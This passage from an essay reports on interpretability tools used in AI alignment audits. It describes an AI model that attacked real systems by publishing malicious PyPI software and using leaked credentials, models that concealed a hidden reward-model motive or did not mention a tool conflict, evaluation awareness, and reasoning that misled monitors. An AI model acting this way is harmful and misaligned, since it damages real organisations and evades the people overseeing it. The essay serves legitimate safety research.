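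$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Training adjusts both models together. The reconstructor learns to get closer to the right vector, and the verbaliser gets a reward when its text leads to a good reconstruction.

A text can score well on this measure without being true or even readable. Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given such a vector in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each token. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions,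 shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to use the ordinary meaning of the text.

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 means that 20 to 40% of the variance is missing from the reconstruction. The score does not show whether the missing part matters to the model's behaviour.

### What NLAs showed in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

In the rigged-tool case, the NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it used the tool and later looked back to that answer instead of the tool's result. They mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive.

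The researchers checked this account with attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly a model's internal features influence one another and the output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, which came from the model's own calculation, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool. This is a good explanation of why Opus wrote 491, but a weaker one of why it didn't mention the conflict, since it could have written 491 and added that the tool gave a different answer.

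NLAs also helped researchers find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before anything in the user's text plausibly suggested it. The word "vodka" came later, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it.

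Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. They would have had little reason to search if they had studied only correct English replies.

The audit also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is in a test. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is poor evidence of how it behaves in use. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each reply and counted the reply as showing awareness if the description of any of them referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness in 16% of replies in a test for destructive actions during coding, although Opus never mentioned a suspicion in that test. The figure was 26% on a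 well-known coding benchmark and less than 1% in ordinary conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training.

Counting a reply when any of 50 tokens is flagged makes false alarms more likely. A method that wrongly flagged one token in a thousand would count about 5% of replies by chance, so the low rate in ordinary conversations is important evidence that this method does better. When the researchers made the prompts of eleven tests more realistic, the measure fell or stayed about the same in every case, as expected.

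The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a test of whether Opus would resort to blackmail, the model said it suspected a test in more replies than the NLA flagged. The measure covers only fifty tokens of a reply that can be thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it to compare tests, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

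NLAs also invent details. When Opus was completing a rhyme about a carrot, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. An auditor can catch that kind of error by reading the prompt, but can't check claims about the model's unspoken reasoning this way. The researchers therefore give more weight to general themes and to claims that recur at several tokens, and look for supporting evidence from other methods.

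One such check is editing the description. In a small experiment, a user asked Opus for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activity at one token. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often. This is evidence that the description captured something the model was using, although the original behaviour was fragile and did not reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

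### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included invented documents about a study that had found 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. One bias described in the documents was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why.

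An automated auditor had to discover that the model behaved oddly because it was exploiting what it had learned about the biases of reward models. With an NLA but no access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15% of its attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for looking inside the model. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases.

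NLAs mainly helped the auditor connect the odd behaviours to their common cause. They did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found. They made no difference when the auditor could search the text collection containing the invented documents, because a search for "reward model" found those documents almost immediately. An auditor of a real model may have no such documents to find.

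The layer the vector comes from matters too. Explanations from an NLA trained just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models. Those from an NLA trained two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases, but not reward models. An auditor who used only the later layer could have found the biases without finding the motive behind them.

A success rate of 15% is a large improvement for an auditor trying to find a motive, but a failed audit at that rate is almost no evidence that there isn't one. If the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has such a motive, and the method never raises a false alarm, one failed audit lowers the chance only to 46%.

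### A real attack

Anthropic used NLAs again when it investigated the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of secret data from a fictional company. It was wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access. The model published malicious software on PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python packages, expecting its target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into a security company's live database.

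In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. That explanation relied on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew it and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

Much of the evidence came from showing the model altered or isolated parts of the record. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged 79% of them to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions. The investigators also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. Adding evidence that the network was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was, or might be, real from about 11% to 88%. But the model went on to act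 outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. An unmistakable statement that a host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The investigators then looked for doubts inside the model that it had not written down. The model explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. Another tool found activity associated with words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. When the model answered later questions, some NLA descriptions portrayed it as building a justification for continuing. These descriptions may only reflect the answer itself, since the model was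 arguing that its actions were harmless.

Anthropic seems right that this internal evidence is inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggests that the model's statements did not reflect its internal state. The reruns are stronger evidence because they show what changes the model's actions, while the NLA results show only what the activity resembles. The internal evidence was still worth collecting because the written reasoning had misled both people and software. Monitors that read the reasoning would have missed this incident because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

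A second incident shows why investigators have to consider the outputs a model might have produced instead. An unreleased research model broke into other companies' systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The transcript alone could have misled an investigator into concluding that the model stops when it realises its targets are real. The investigators had to explain why the model usually continued, as well as why it stopped once.

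Some investigators cannot look inside the model. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry notes that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in METR's 91-page report. METR also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers.

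Anthropic also acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise in which the task had no permitted solution and there were mixed signs of whether the setting was real. It did not find a single root cause in the training. Anthropic could partly diagnose the misalignment afterward, but a pre-release claim that the misalignment was absent would have been wrong.

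### What an audit report could state about coverage

A report could begin with how many inputs there were, where they came from and how they differ from expected use. One overall failure rate is not enough. After the incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the four it already knew about. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate set of cybersecurity tests by AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave a model no opportunity to do anything similar, so even that many transcripts provide little evidence of how a model behaves when it has one.

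For an explanation of short answers, the report could give error agreement and correct agreement separately, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for circuits. For a long transcript, an auditor could report how often the behaviour recurs on a rerun, and how much that rate changes when the auditor changes the proposed cause. For example, Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 persisted partly because it was already committed to a course of action. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

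An auditor also needs to know how reliable the explanation method is. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against alternatives. An auditor could therefore report how often the method identifies a flaw in a model that has none, and how often it misses a planted flaw.

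Finally, the report could list what remains unexplained. For the evaluation-awareness results, that would include every token outside the 50 sampled from each reply, the layers the NLA did not read, and the 20 to 40% of variance that its descriptions did not capture. For the rigged tool, it would include why Opus did not mention the 492.
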